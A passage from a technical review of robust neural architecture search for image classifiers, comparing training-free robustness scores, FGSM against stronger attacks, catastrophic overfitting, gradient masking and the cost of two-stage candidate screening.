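| synflow | 2.8 hours | 77.08% | 45.95% | 26.50% | 42.45% | 52.96% |
| DrNAS | 13.0 hours | 86.45% | 54.66% | 6.44% | 52.40% | 55.80% |
| AdvRush | 69.8 hours | 85.98% | 53.89% | 6.68% | 51.88% | 55.37% |

CRoZe has the highest mean only because of its accuracy under CW. Without that attack, the means are 65.1% for CRoZe, 67.5% for AdvRush and 68.1% for DrNAS. Accuracy under CW is far below accuracy under AutoAttack, so CW apparently was not limited to the same perturbation budget. Under AutoAttack, the search for clean accuracy found an architecture 4.3 points more robust than CRoZe's. CRoZe's main advantage here is its search time, which was a fifteenth of AdvRush's.

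### The neural tangent kernel

Several other scores rely on the neural tangent kernel (NTK). For two images xᵢ and xⱼ, it is

k(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ⟨∂f(xᵢ)/∂W, ∂f(xⱼ)/∂W⟩,

the dot product of the gradients of the network's output f with respect to its weights W. It measures how much a small training step on one image changes the output for the other. For N images, the values form an N × N matrix. If two images have perpendicular gradients of length 1, the matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and training can adjust each output separately. If their gradients are identical, all four entries are 1, and every step moves both outputs together. The smallest eigenvalue is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. In the theoretical limit of infinitely wide layers, the kernel stays constant during training, and the training error shrinks at least as fast as exp(−λt), where λ is the smallest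 eigenvalue and t is training time. The kernel at random weights then predicts how well training will go. Real networks have finite width, so for them the prediction is approximate.

Wu and colleagues extended this theory to adversarial training. In their analysis, the bound on a network's clean error after purely adversarial training depends on the kernel of attacked images. The bound on its robust error depends on the kernel of images attacked twice. The second attack starts where the first ended, so the total change can exceed ε.

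Wu and colleagues then computed such kernels for the untrained architectures of NAS-RobBench-201, using clean images and images attacked once or twice with FGSM or PGD. Kernels from attacked images correlated better with accuracy after adversarial training than kernels from clean images did. FGSM images generally gave a better correlation than PGD images, so Wu and colleagues recommend FGSM for guiding a search.

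They do not explain why FGSM does better than PGD. One possible reason is that PGD adapts its steps to the loss surface of a network with random weights, and training will replace that surface. Finding the worst case on that surface more precisely would then have no benefit. The result favours FGSM, which also takes less computation.

The computed score replaces the smallest eigenvalue used in the theory with the Frobenius norm of the kernel matrix, which is faster to compute but depends mostly on the largest eigenvalues. In the example with two images, the matrix whose smallest eigenvalue is larger has the smaller Frobenius norm, 1.41 compared with 2. The reported agreement is therefore an empirical result that the theory does not guarantee.

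### A bound on the adversarial loss

Feng, Ou and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Cost Proxy for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation*, combine the kernel with the curvature penalty from AdvRush. They start from the limit on training error and apply it to adversarial images x̂:

loss on x̂ after training ≤ exp(−λ̂t) · loss on x̂ before training,

where λ̂ is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel of adversarial images. To avoid generating these images, they replace both factors on the right. The score is

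R = −exp(t · K) · ‖∇ₓL(x + hz*) − ∇ₓL(x)‖ / h,

where K is the average entry of the kernel matrix for clean images and z* is the FGSM direction scaled to length 1. A higher R is supposed to mean a more robust architecture. They compute K from 25 images and 50 weights in each of 11 layers, with t = 5 × 10⁶ and h = 50.

Replacing λ̂ with K takes two steps, and neither follows from the theory. The first replaces the smallest eigenvalue with the average entry, K, but the two can rank networks in opposite orders. In the two-image example, K is 0.5 for the matrix whose smallest eigenvalue is 1, and 1 for the matrix whose smallest eigenvalue is 0. The second step changes the sign, from −λ̂ to +K. Feng and colleagues changed it because they found that the clean kernel's value rises with clean accuracy and falls with adversarial accuracy. Their appendix offers a proof, but it introduces an adjustable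 margin that would make the equation true for any two numbers. The sign is therefore based only on what they observed in one search space. That pattern could not hold in NAS-RobBench-201, where clean and robust accuracy rank the architectures almost identically.

The curvature factor replaces the initial loss on adversarial images. The theorem behind it requires the loss gradient to point along the direction of greatest curvature. To support this condition, Feng and colleagues cite an alignment of 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after it, where 1 is perfect. Both figures come from trained networks, but the score is computed on networks with random weights.

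Although the score is presented as needing no adversarial examples, its calculation takes a gradient at the perturbed image x + hz*, which differs from an FGSM image only in step size. The calculation does avoid repeated attack steps.

To test the score, Feng and colleagues adversarially trained 223 architectures from the DARTS search space and published the results as Tiny-RobustBench. The score had a τ of 0.33 with adversarial accuracy, so it ordered about two-thirds of all pairs of architectures correctly. Six earlier scores, including synflow, snip and jacov, ranged from −0.14 to 0.23, and a seventh, MGM, had a τ of −0.29. MGM is the average kernel entry, K, so K with its sign reversed has a τ of 0.29, close to the full score's 0.33.

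The curvature factor seems to add little to the ranking. τ stayed at 0.33 whether h was 0.5, 5, 50, 500 or 5,000. At h = 50, each colour value of a CIFAR-10 image moves by about 0.9, which is nearly the whole range if inputs run from 0 to 1. At h = 5,000, it moves by about 90, far outside the range of any image. If the factor measured curvature near the image and mattered much to the ranking, the ranking should change with h.

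On the clean-trained networks of NAS-Bench-201, τ was 0.38 for all four attacks at 0.1/255. At larger budgets it rose to about 0.47 for FGSM, fell for PGD and disappeared for APGD and Square Attack. Feng and colleagues attribute this to accuracies near zero. They recommend testing on adversarially trained networks, but do not compare τ under different attacks in their Tiny-RobustBench results.

A search using the score as its objective selected one of 1,000 random DARTS architectures. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, that architecture had 85.60% clean accuracy, 52.75% under PGD-20 and 49.97% under AutoAttack. Results vary between runs, and this is the better one. A separate test with two searches averaged 51.98% under PGD-20, compared with 51.53% for nwot, whose results had a standard deviation of 0.89 points.

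Feng and colleagues did not include CRoZe in their ranking on Tiny-RobustBench and compared only the architecture it had found. They report 69.21% accuracy under PGD-7 for their own architecture and 52.17% for CRoZe's, but the 17-point gap shrinks to 1.8 points under AutoAttack. They describe PGD-7 as taking steps of 0.8/255, so seven steps move a pixel by at most 5.6/255, less than the budget of 8/255. They copied CRoZe's PGD-7 figure from Ha and colleagues, who probably used a stronger version of the attack.

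The score also doesn't measure how easily a network can be trained. Among 1,000 architectures, most of the 100 with the highest scores had no skip connections, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that such networks can be hard to train because their gradients vanish. By contrast, the ten most robust architectures in NAS-RobBench-201 usually have a skip connection on one edge.

### R-Score and comparisons between the scores

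Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TRNAS*, introduced a third score for robustness, R-Score, which combines an untrained network's linear activation capability with the consistency of its features. They take the first as a measure of sensitivity to small local changes and relate the second to Lipschitz continuity, a limit on how fast a network's output can change with its input. The abstract attributes the saving to skipping adversarial training and does not mention avoiding perturbed images.

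The supplement to *TRNAS* compares the speed of the three scores on the same computer. CRoZe took 2.04 seconds per architecture, R-Score 2.42 and the score of Feng and colleagues 4.66. Feng and colleagues had earlier reported that their search was faster than CRoZe's, at 0.017 GPU days against 0.2. Their search scored 1,000 architectures and CRoZe's 5,000, so the times per architecture were about 1.5 and 3.5 seconds, on different hardware.

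Yang and colleagues also found that CRoZe and the score of Feng and colleagues sometimes give the same value to architectures with clearly different robust accuracies. In the examples they plot, adversarial accuracy varies by several points while the score of Feng and colleagues stays at about −10¹⁰⁰. The exponential can apparently become too large to be useful when t is as large as 5 × 10⁶.

The next table gives the accuracy of architectures that different searches chose from NAS-RobBench-201. The rows for KNAS, nwot and random search come from Wu and colleagues, and the others come from the supplement to *TRNAS*. KNAS is a kernel score, computed here from PGD images, and SWAP is an activation-pattern score for clean accuracy. Both attacks use a budget of 8/255.

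| Search | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Score | 79.6% | 53.5% | 48.1% |
| SWAP | 78.2% | 52.3% | 47.2% |
| Feng and colleagues | 77.9% | 51.9% | 47.0% |
| CRoZe | 77.2% | 51.4% | 42.7% |
| KNAS | 76.7% | 52.1% | 47.2% |
| nwot | 76.6% | 52.0% | 47.1% |
| Random search, clean accuracy of 150 trained networks | 77.9% | 52.0% | 47.0% |

The PGD figure for CRoZe may be a misprint. It is 8.7 points below CRoZe's FGSM accuracy, whereas the gap is between 4.9 and 5.4 points in every other row. A PGD accuracy near 46.5% would be consistent with the other rows.

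Most of these searches did about as well as a random search that could look up the results of 150 fully trained networks, which is good for scores that need no training. But SWAP and nwot, which target clean accuracy, match or beat CRoZe and the score of Feng and colleagues under PGD. Clean and robust rankings are so similar in this search space that it can reveal little advantage from scores designed for robustness.

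The most robust architecture that Yang and colleagues identified in the space came from a search using R-Score. The search also removed weak operations before comparing architectures and selected for small networks as well as a high score, so the result reflects the whole procedure, not R-Score alone. In the DARTS space, 20 repeated searches averaged 52.96% accuracy under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 0.38 points. The best published results are 52.63% for CRoZe and 52.75% for the score of Feng and colleagues, both within one standard deviation of that average.

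Larger differences appear on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. The supplement to *TRNAS* gives these accuracies after adversarial training, with RoBoT as another search that needs no training:

| Search | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Score | 54.69% | 42.54% | 18.48% |
| SWAP | 51.28% | 40.85% | 11.88% |
| Feng and colleagues | 52.83% | 32.81% | 15.72% |
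| RoBoT | 54.30% | 23.93% | 18.17% |
| CRoZe | 54.28% | 22.09% | 17.28% |

Under FGSM, R-Score's architecture is 18.6 points more accurate than RoBoT's, but under PGD-20 the lead is only 0.3 points. SWAP's architecture ranks second under FGSM and last under PGD-20. Even the PGD figures are uncertain, since Feng and colleagues report 6.08% for CRoZe on the same dataset, 11 points below the value in this table. That discrepancy is larger than the difference between any two searches under PGD-20.

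## Why a good FGSM or Jacobian score can be false

FGSM accuracy depends on the network's output at a single perturbed image, and the Jacobian norm depends on its slope at the clean image. A network can score well on both and still misclassify images between those two points. The cause may be the architecture, the training or the loss that the attack uses.

### Curvature between the clean image and the FGSM image

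Let m be the gap between the logit of the correct class and the highest wrong logit, so the network is right as long as m is positive. Suppose that along the FGSM direction

m(t) = 0.1 − t + 1.5t²,

where t = 0 is the clean image and t = 1 is the edge of the perturbation budget. FGSM jumps straight to t = 1, where m = 0.6. The label holds, and by a wider gap than on the clean image. But a step of 0.25 already gives m = 0.1 − 0.25 + 0.094 = −0.056, and the network errs everywhere between t = 0.12 and t = 0.54. PGD with steps of 0.25 therefore succeeds with its first step.

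The gradient at t = 0 does not reveal this curvature either. The slope there is −1 whatever number stands in front of t², as a comparison of four invented networks shows:

| Network | Gap m(t) | Slope at t = 0 | Gap at t = 1 | Lowest gap up to t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 − t | −1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| B | 0.1 − t + 1.5t² | −1 | 0.6 | −0.07 |
| C | 0.1 − t + 2.6t² | −1 | 1.7 | 0.004 |
| D | 0.1 − 0.1t − 2t² + 2.6t³ | −0.1 | 0.6 | −0.13 |

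A, B and C have the same gap and the same slope at the clean image, so a score based on those two numbers is the same for all three, but C has no adversarial example in this direction. D passes both tests because it has a shallow slope at the clean image and the right label at t = 1, but its gap falls further below zero than B's.

The slope gives some warning about B, since dividing the gap by the slope predicts an error at t = 0.1, close to the true value of 0.12. Comparing the slopes at both ends would show the problem with both B and D, because B's slope changes from −1 to 2 and D's from −0.1 to 3.7. The curvature penalty in AdvRush relies on this kind of comparison.

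Running FGSM at several budgets can also reveal curvature like B's. The attack fools B with a quarter of the budget but fails with all of it. If the loss were nearly linear, the larger step would be at least as harmful. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in a real network trained on FGSM images at a fixed budget. Its FGSM accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255.

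### How FGSM training creates the curvature

Training on FGSM images lowers the loss at t = 1 and puts no direct pressure on the points before it. The network can meet this demand by keeping the loss low throughout the budget, or by bending the loss so that FGSM steps over the adversarial examples. The second outcome is catastrophic overfitting, a name that comes from Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with several versions of FGSM and attacked them at 8/255 with 50 steps of PGD and ten random restarts:

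| Starting point in training | Step size | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Random point | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random point | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random point | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

Clean accuracy does not indicate which networks failed. Wong and colleagues suggested that random starts help by spreading the training images across the whole perturbation budget instead of only its corners.

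Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked a ResNet-18 during training. Around epoch 23, its PGD accuracy collapsed from 40.1% to 0.0% while its FGSM accuracy jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Before the collapse, the average PGD loss had never exceeded the FGSM loss by more than 5%. FGSM was therefore a very good proxy for PGD until the collapse made it useless for that purpose.

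They also measured gradient alignment, the average cosine between the loss gradient at an image and at a random point within the budget. The alignment is 1 if the loss is linear in that region. At the collapse it dropped from 0.95 to 0.05, so the gradient at the clean image no longer predicted the gradient nearby.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments count against Wong and colleagues' explanation of random starts. Training on PGD images that they had moved to the corners of the budget gave 50.6% robust accuracy, compared with 50.5% from ordinary PGD training. With early stopping, FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start reached 45.4%, about the same as the 45.6% from FGSM with a random start. Andriushchenko and Flammarion conclude that a random start helps by making the average perturbation shorter in L2, which keeps the linear approximation more accurate. But random-start training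 still collapsed at a budget of 10/255.

They reproduced the collapse in a network with only one convolutional layer and four filters, so it does not require depth. One filter had become an edge detector that amplified pixel noise. Tiny changes to the image then switched many units on or off, which changed the gradient. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find particular filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

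Later work examines what the network learns from the attacked images. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports that, before the collapse, a few training images already have a lower loss after the attack than before it. Network B behaves this way, with a gap that widens from 0.1 to 0.6. *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2023) argues that the network learns to recognise the perturbation itself, and that the channels that do so suppress those that respond to the image. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the perturbation to the trigger in a backdoor attack, a planted pattern that a network learns to associate with an answer. Both accounts help explain why accuracy on FGSM images can exceed accuracy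 on clean ones, which curvature alone does not imply.

After catastrophic overfitting, gradient descent has almost nothing to push the weights back, because the training loss changes little as robustness is lost (Pan, 2026, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*). Pan saved a ResNet-18 every 100 batches, along with a running average of its weights. Within one interval, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11% and clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%, while the averaged weights stayed robust. Pan then measured loss and robustness along a straight line from the averaged weights to the weights that had lost robustness. The training loss varied by at most 7.5% along this line, but robustness fell by 69 to 77%.

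A few PGD steps may not expose the collapse. In Pan's experiment, accuracy under three PGD steps of 2/255 each rose to 86% while accuracy under PGD-10 collapsed. Three such steps move a pixel by at most 6/255 from its starting value. Teymourian and colleagues also found deceptively high FGSM accuracy at that distance.

A few collapsed candidates can spoil the result of an architecture search. Suppose 1,000 candidates train on FGSM images, ten of them collapse, and FGSM accuracy ranks the other 990 perfectly. The collapsed candidates have FGSM accuracies near 87%, compared with about 43% for sound candidates, so they take the first ten places although they belong in the last ten. Spearman's ρ is still 0.94, but P@10 is zero and the search returns a network with no robustness.

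In a supernet, a collapse can affect the weights that all candidates share, which would explain the ρ of 0.085 that Ning and colleagues found after FGSM training. They used a step of 8/255, the size at which Wong and colleagues' network collapsed when the attack started from the clean image.

A score from an untrained network cannot measure this curvature, which appears only during training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found a gradient alignment of 0.85 in a ResNet-18 with random weights and 0.04 after the collapse.

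Gradient norms of trained networks are more useful here. In *Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022), the norm of the loss gradient jumped about sixfold when the collapse happened. A candidate with high FGSM accuracy and an unusually large gradient norm is therefore suspect. Penalising the norm during training prevented the collapse and gave 45.9% accuracy under PGD-50, though each epoch took almost twice as long as with a penalty on gradient misalignment.

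### Which architectures collapse

Li and colleagues also changed the architecture and kept plain FGSM training. Their PreActResNet-18 fell to zero robust accuracy with its usual first layer, a convolution that moves across the image one pixel at a time. It kept 47.2% under PGD-50 and 44.4% under AutoAttack when the stride was two pixels. Replacing ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, with a smooth activation function gave 47.0% and 43.0% under the same attacks, but clean accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 83.1% for the larger stride.

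*Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024) found that early layers distort sooner and more severely than late ones, which is consistent with the effect of the first layer. A search space that varies the first layer's stride or the activation function can therefore contain architectures that differ mainly in whether FGSM training works on them.

The clearest evidence concerns downsampling, the operations that shrink the grid of signals inside a network. If an operation simply drops every second value, fine patterns can reappear as false coarse ones, an error called aliasing. Grabinski, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *FrequencyLowCut Pooling*, remove the frequencies that the smaller grid cannot represent before shrinking it. They trained two networks on FGSM images at 8/255 with this operation and four alternatives. The table gives accuracy in percent at the same budget, with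 PGD running for 50 steps:

| Downsampling | PreActResNet-18: FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack | WideResNet-28-10: FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 83.6 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| Blur | 78.4 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 89.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Adaptive blur | 77.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 89.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wavelet | 64.2 | 12.1 | 5.9 | 90.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| FrequencyLowCut | 58.3 | 38.4 | 36.7 | 53.8 | 39.5 | 38.4 |

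FGSM accuracy ranks the five operations in almost the reverse order of PGD accuracy. The ρ between the two, computed for this report, is −0.9 for PreActResNet-18 and −0.97 for WideResNet-28-10. For both architectures, a search over these operations that maximized FGSM accuracy would choose a network with practically no robustness and rank the only robust one last.

Under standard training, the new operation barely changed PreActResNet-18's FGSM accuracy, which was 34.1% with the usual downsampling and 34.7% without aliasing. The operation helped when the network was trained with FGSM, so a search over clean-trained candidates would have been unlikely to pick it. *Fix your downsampling ASAP!* (2023) repeated such tests with three random seeds per network and a second alias-free operation, which again gave higher PGD accuracy than standard downsampling.

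Network size also seems to matter. He and colleagues found that the collapse happened earlier in WideResNet-28-10 than in ResNet-18. *ZeroGrad* (2021) ignores the smallest gradient values when building the attack, and it had to ignore more of them to protect a wide network. The paper suggests that additional filters make a network more vulnerable, but this is only a hypothesis.

Results for vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, are mixed. Li and colleagues trained a compact transformer on FGSM images without the collapse, even at a budget of 16/255, and Teymourian and colleagues found transformers less prone to it. *Blacksmith* (2023), however, treats the collapse as a problem in transformers too and reports that remedies designed for convolutional networks work poorly on them.

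A single training run may not show whether an architecture is prone to collapse. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) trained the same ResNet-18 architecture with more than twenty fast adversarial training methods, using three seeds each. With ELLE, a method that encourages a locally linear loss, AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 averaged 32.5% with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. These figures are consistent with two runs near 47% and one near 3%.

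By the same arithmetic, the failed ELLE run would still have had about 47% accuracy under PGD-10, the attack Pan and Yao used to choose which version of each network to keep. If so, even a ten-step attack did not reveal the failure. A search that trains each candidate once on FGSM images may therefore rank candidates partly by chance in training, as well as by architecture.

### Confident predictions and flat cross-entropy

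Multi-step attacks can also overestimate robustness if they use the gradient of cross-entropy. With two classes, this gradient is −1/(1 + eᵐ) times the gradient of m, where m is the correct class's logit minus the other logit. The multiplier's magnitude is 0.5 when the logits are tied, 0.007 when m is 5 and 0.000000002 when m is 20, so scaling up the logits can flatten the loss.

FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, so a small gradient doesn't weaken the attack until rounding affects it. In 32-bit arithmetic, the probability of the correct class rounds to exactly 1 when its logit exceeds the others by about 17. The loss gradient with respect to that logit is then zero, so the attack only raises the wrong logits and doesn't lower the correct one. At gaps above about 100, the wrong classes' probabilities also round to zero, and the whole gradient becomes zero.

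The gradient of CW's score gap does not shrink as the model becomes more confident. It is the difference between the gradients of the highest wrong logit and the correct one, with no probability factor.

Sun and colleagues attacked eight networks that other researchers trained with various defences. The table gives accuracy in percent on 500 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. MI-FGSM and CW ran for 50 steps. The last column gives accuracy under a sequence of attacks. A search program assembled this sequence against the first network in the table, mostly from attacks that target several wrong classes in turn.

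| Training method | Architecture | FGSM | PGD-7 | MI-FGSM | CW | Searched attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | ResNet-50 | 61.2 | 54.6 | 53.2 | 53.4 | 50.8 |
| AWP | WideResNet-28-10 | 66.8 | 63.0 | 61.8 | 59.8 | 59.2 |
| AWP | WideResNet-34-10 | 62.6 | 57.8 | 57.0 | 55.4 | 54.8 |
| MART | WideResNet-28-10 | 69.2 | 63.4 | 62.0 | 58.0 | 56.6 |
| TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | 60.6 | 55.2 | 53.8 | 52.4 | 51.6 |
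| Feature Scatter | WideResNet-28-10 | 78.2 | 68.6 | 65.6 | 50.6 | 38.4 |
| Interpolation | WideResNet-28-10 | 78.4 | 70.6 | 71.4 | 62.0 | 36.6 |
| Regularization | ResNet-18 | 80.2 | 58.8 | 57.4 | 35.6 | 5.0 |

The Feature Scatter network is 11.4 points more accurate than the AWP network of the same architecture under FGSM, but 9.2 points less accurate under CW. (AWP, adversarial weight perturbation, perturbs both the weights and the images during adversarial training.) Across all eight networks, the FGSM ranking has a correlation (ρ) of about 0.74 with the PGD ranking and −0.05 with the CW ranking, both calculated for this report.

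The loss seems to matter more than the number of steps. MI-FGSM took 50 steps, as CW did, but it kept the cross-entropy loss and ranked the eight networks exactly as PGD-7 did. Accuracy was higher under MI-FGSM than under CW by 15 points for Feature Scatter and 22 points for Regularization. For the two AWP networks, TRADES and ordinary PGD training, accuracy under the two attacks differed by no more than about two points. Flat cross-entropy probably explains this pattern, but Sun and colleagues did not measure the networks' confidence or the size of their gradients.

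CW can also overstate robustness. Interpolation has the highest CW accuracy of the eight networks, at 62.0%, but its accuracy falls to 36.6% under the searched attack. The three networks that rank highest under FGSM rank lowest under the searched attack, in exactly the reverse order. Among the other five, the FGSM and CW rankings agree well (ρ = 0.9).

These networks differ mainly in how their developers trained them, so −0.05 is not an estimate of how well FGSM and CW agree across architectures. The four WideResNet-28-10 networks, for example, share one architecture, yet the searched attack completely reverses their FGSM ranking. This source of error largely disappears when a search trains every candidate the same way. PGD and CW agreed with a ρ of 0.98 across the 13 architectures that Sun and colleagues found by search and trained alike.

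The comparison matters more for searches that vary training as well as architecture, as NERO-Net does by evolving each candidate's optimiser and learning rate. Such a search could raise its FGSM score through training settings that make the loss flat. Architecture could have a similar effect if some candidates produce much larger logits than others under the same training, but the eight defended networks cannot show whether this happens.

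The anti-bandit network, which ranked first under FGSM and last under AutoAttack, may have several of these faults. Its large drop in accuracy from FGSM to PGD suggests curvature, and the further drop under AutoAttack may come from AutoAttack's different loss function or its gradient-free attack.

### Operations that can mask gradients

Researchers knew about gradient masking (misleading gradients that make a network look robust) before they began to use FGSM in architecture searches. Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that Tramèr and colleagues observed in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) that the FGSM and PGD directions can diverge after FGSM training. Wong and colleagues list *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, among the works that defeated many proposed defences.

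The risk of a false score in a search depends partly on which operations the candidates may use. In an extreme case, an operation rounds its input to the nearest tenth. It turns both 0.52 and 0.54 into 0.5, so its derivative is zero except at the jumps, but a change from 0.54 to 0.56 raises its output from 0.5 to 0.6. If every path through a network contains such an operation, the gradient is zero and FGSM returns the clean image. The network's Jacobian norm is then zero, the best possible value, and its FGSM accuracy equals its clean accuracy.

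PGD and CW would also fail against the rounding network, because they need the same derivative. Square Attack would still work, because it only compares outputs. Training such a network by gradient descent requires a substitute for the missing derivative, and an attack that uses the same substitute gets a usable gradient. The false score therefore arises when the scoring code omits the substitute used in training.

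Steep sigmoid functions nearly round their inputs. They are almost flat on either side of a sudden rise, so the Jacobian can be tiny at an image even though a perturbation within the budget can completely change the output. Operations that stay random at test time, such as added noise, give a different gradient on each pass. FGSM uses only one of these gradients, whereas an attack that averages many can find a direction that works on most passes.

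The search space of Sun and colleagues contains none of these. It offers separable and dilated convolutions, average and max pooling, skip connections and an operation that removes the connection. Max pooling is the most likely of these to mislead a single-step attack. It passes on only the largest value in a small window, so its gradient reaches only the value that is currently largest.

Suppose a max-pooling window contains the values 1.0 and 0.95, and an attack can change each by up to 0.2 to lower the output. FGSM lowers only the first value, to 0.8, so the output falls from 1.0 to 0.95. An attack that lowers the current largest value by 0.1 at each step brings the output down to 0.8 after four steps. FGSM therefore achieves a quarter of the possible reduction. PGD can overcome this problem because the cause is a form of curvature, not a missing gradient.

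NAS-Bench-201 has no max pooling, and its networks show little sign of masked gradients after standard training. If their gradients were masked, Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, should do more damage than PGD or APGD, which do. In the tests by Jung and colleagues at 1/255, it did far less. FGSM's errors in that space therefore look more like the result of curvature than of masked gradients.

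## Screening with a cheap score and checking with stronger attacks

A search can rate every candidate with a fast score, shortlist the best few, and rank the shortlist again with a stronger attack. The fast score then only has to get good candidates onto the shortlist, in any order.

### The computation saved

Suppose the fast score takes c minutes per candidate and the strong attack takes s. With N candidates and a shortlist of K, the two-stage procedure takes Nc + Ks minutes, and attacking everything strongly takes Ns. Ning and colleagues needed 3 minutes per candidate for FGSM on half their validation images and 25 minutes for PGD-7 on all of them. For 1,000 candidates and a shortlist of 50, the times are:

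| Procedure | Minutes | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM on all candidates | 1,000 × 3 | 50 |
| FGSM on all, then PGD-7 on 50 | 1,000 × 3 + 50 × 25 | 71 |
| PGD-7 on all candidates | 1,000 × 25 | 417 |

The second stage adds 21 hours, bringing the whole procedure to about a sixth of the time needed to run PGD-7 on every candidate. That fraction is c/s + K/N, here 0.12 + 0.05. The first term doesn't depend on the shortlist, so shortening the shortlist can't raise the saving above 88%. A longer shortlist is still practical, since 100 candidates would bring the total to 92 hours.

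The saving grows with the strength of the second attack. On the A^3D platform, a 50-step attack took about 24 times as long as FGSM on the same images. At that ratio, attacking one candidate would take about 2.4 hours. Attacking all 1,000 would take 100 days, while the two-stage procedure would take about a week.

Ning and colleagues added an even faster stage before FGSM. Their prediction network assessed about 20,000 architectures, and they ran an attack on only 3% of these. The search took 1.3 GPU days.

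None of these times includes training, which would take up most of the search if every candidate needed its own adversarial training.

### What imperfect agreement costs

Suppose that the proxy and the target (accuracy under the strong attack) are jointly normal with correlation r. Measure both in standard deviations from their means. The highest of 200 proxy scores is then 2.75 on average, and the candidate that has it lies on average

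2.75 × r

above the mean of the target. The next table compares choosing this candidate directly with attacking the proxy's top ten and keeping the best of them.

| Correlation r | Best by the proxy alone | Best of the proxy's top ten | Best of all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 2.66 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| 0.70 | 1.92 | 2.60 | 2.75 |

The correlation ρ between FGSM and PGD accuracy was 0.97 in Ning and colleagues' supernet and 0.70 among the 13 searched architectures on the A^3D platform. The PGD accuracies of those 13 had a standard deviation of 4.7 points. With that spread, choosing an architecture by FGSM accuracy alone would lose 0.4 points of PGD accuracy at a correlation of 0.97 and 3.9 points at 0.70. A shortlist of ten would reduce the loss at 0.70 to 0.7 points, nearly as good as the result at 0.97 without a shortlist.

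This calculation assumes that the second stage measures the target exactly. If the second stage measures PGD-7 accuracy with a supernet's shared weights and the target is AutoAttack accuracy after separate training, errors in its ranking add to the loss.

Agreement also falls among the best candidates, even under the normal model. A random sample includes poor architectures that are easy to identify with any score. Among the top 5% by the proxy, the scores vary much less but their errors are as large as before, so a correlation of 0.97 over all candidates falls to 0.83, and one of 0.70 falls to 0.34. Real scores can do worse, because a search that picks the highest values also picks candidates whose errors happen to be large and favourable.

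A second stage removes candidates with falsely high scores, but it can't recover good ones that the first stage rejected. If ten collapsed networks take the first ten places out of 1,000, a shortlist of 50 still has 40 sound candidates. But in the downsampling experiments of Grabinski and colleagues, FGSM ranked the only robust option last of five, so any shortlist of fewer than five would have missed it. Adding a few randomly chosen candidates to the shortlist gives some chance of noticing such a failure.

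### Bi-fidelity search

The evolutionary search of Liu and colleagues uses FGSM at both levels of evaluation, with 2,000 images at the lower level and 10,000 at the higher one. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites this kind of search as a way to reduce the number of high-fidelity robustness evaluations. In Liu and colleagues' search, however, the high-fidelity evaluation reduces sampling noise but doesn't correct FGSM's errors.

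The search's three objectives are the clean and FGSM errors on the smaller set and the predicted average of these two errors on the full set. The prediction model is initially trained on 200 architectures evaluated on the full set. Every 20 generations, the search evaluates ten more architectures on the full set and retrains the model.

After three days, the search returns every non-dominated candidate, meaning one that no other candidate matches on all three objectives and beats on at least one. Liu and colleagues then evaluated these on all the images and kept the ones that were still non-dominated. They compared several versions of the search, each with the same three days:

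| Evaluation during the search | Candidates returned | Left after the full evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 5 | 5 |
| A fifth of the images | 13 | 4 |
| Prediction only (two models) | 18 and 4 | 2 and 3 |
| A fifth of the images plus prediction (two models) | 43 and 91 | 8 and 8 |

They trained the 16 finalists from the last row with PGD-7. One of the best had 85.6% clean accuracy and 53.1% under PGD-20. An architecture of similar size from Ning and colleagues had 84.8% and 53.4%. The bi-fidelity search took about two days to train its one supernet and three days to search. At two days each, training Ning and colleagues' eight supernets would take 16 days before their search began.

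The prediction model's contribution is less clear. On average, the 16 finalists were about half a point more accurate on clean images than the four from the search without predictions, but only 0.2 points more accurate under PGD-20. That 0.2-point gap is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.7 points in PGD-20 accuracy that Ning and colleagues found when they trained each of their own architectures with four seeds.

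Among these 20 trained networks, all strong candidates, ρ with PGD-20 (calculated from the published accuracies) is 0.55 for FGSM and 0.92 for PGD-7, so a final ranking by PGD-7 would be much more reliable than one by FGSM. The choice matters little here because all 20 are within 1.1 points of each other under PGD-20, and the network with the highest FGSM accuracy is only 0.2 points below the best.

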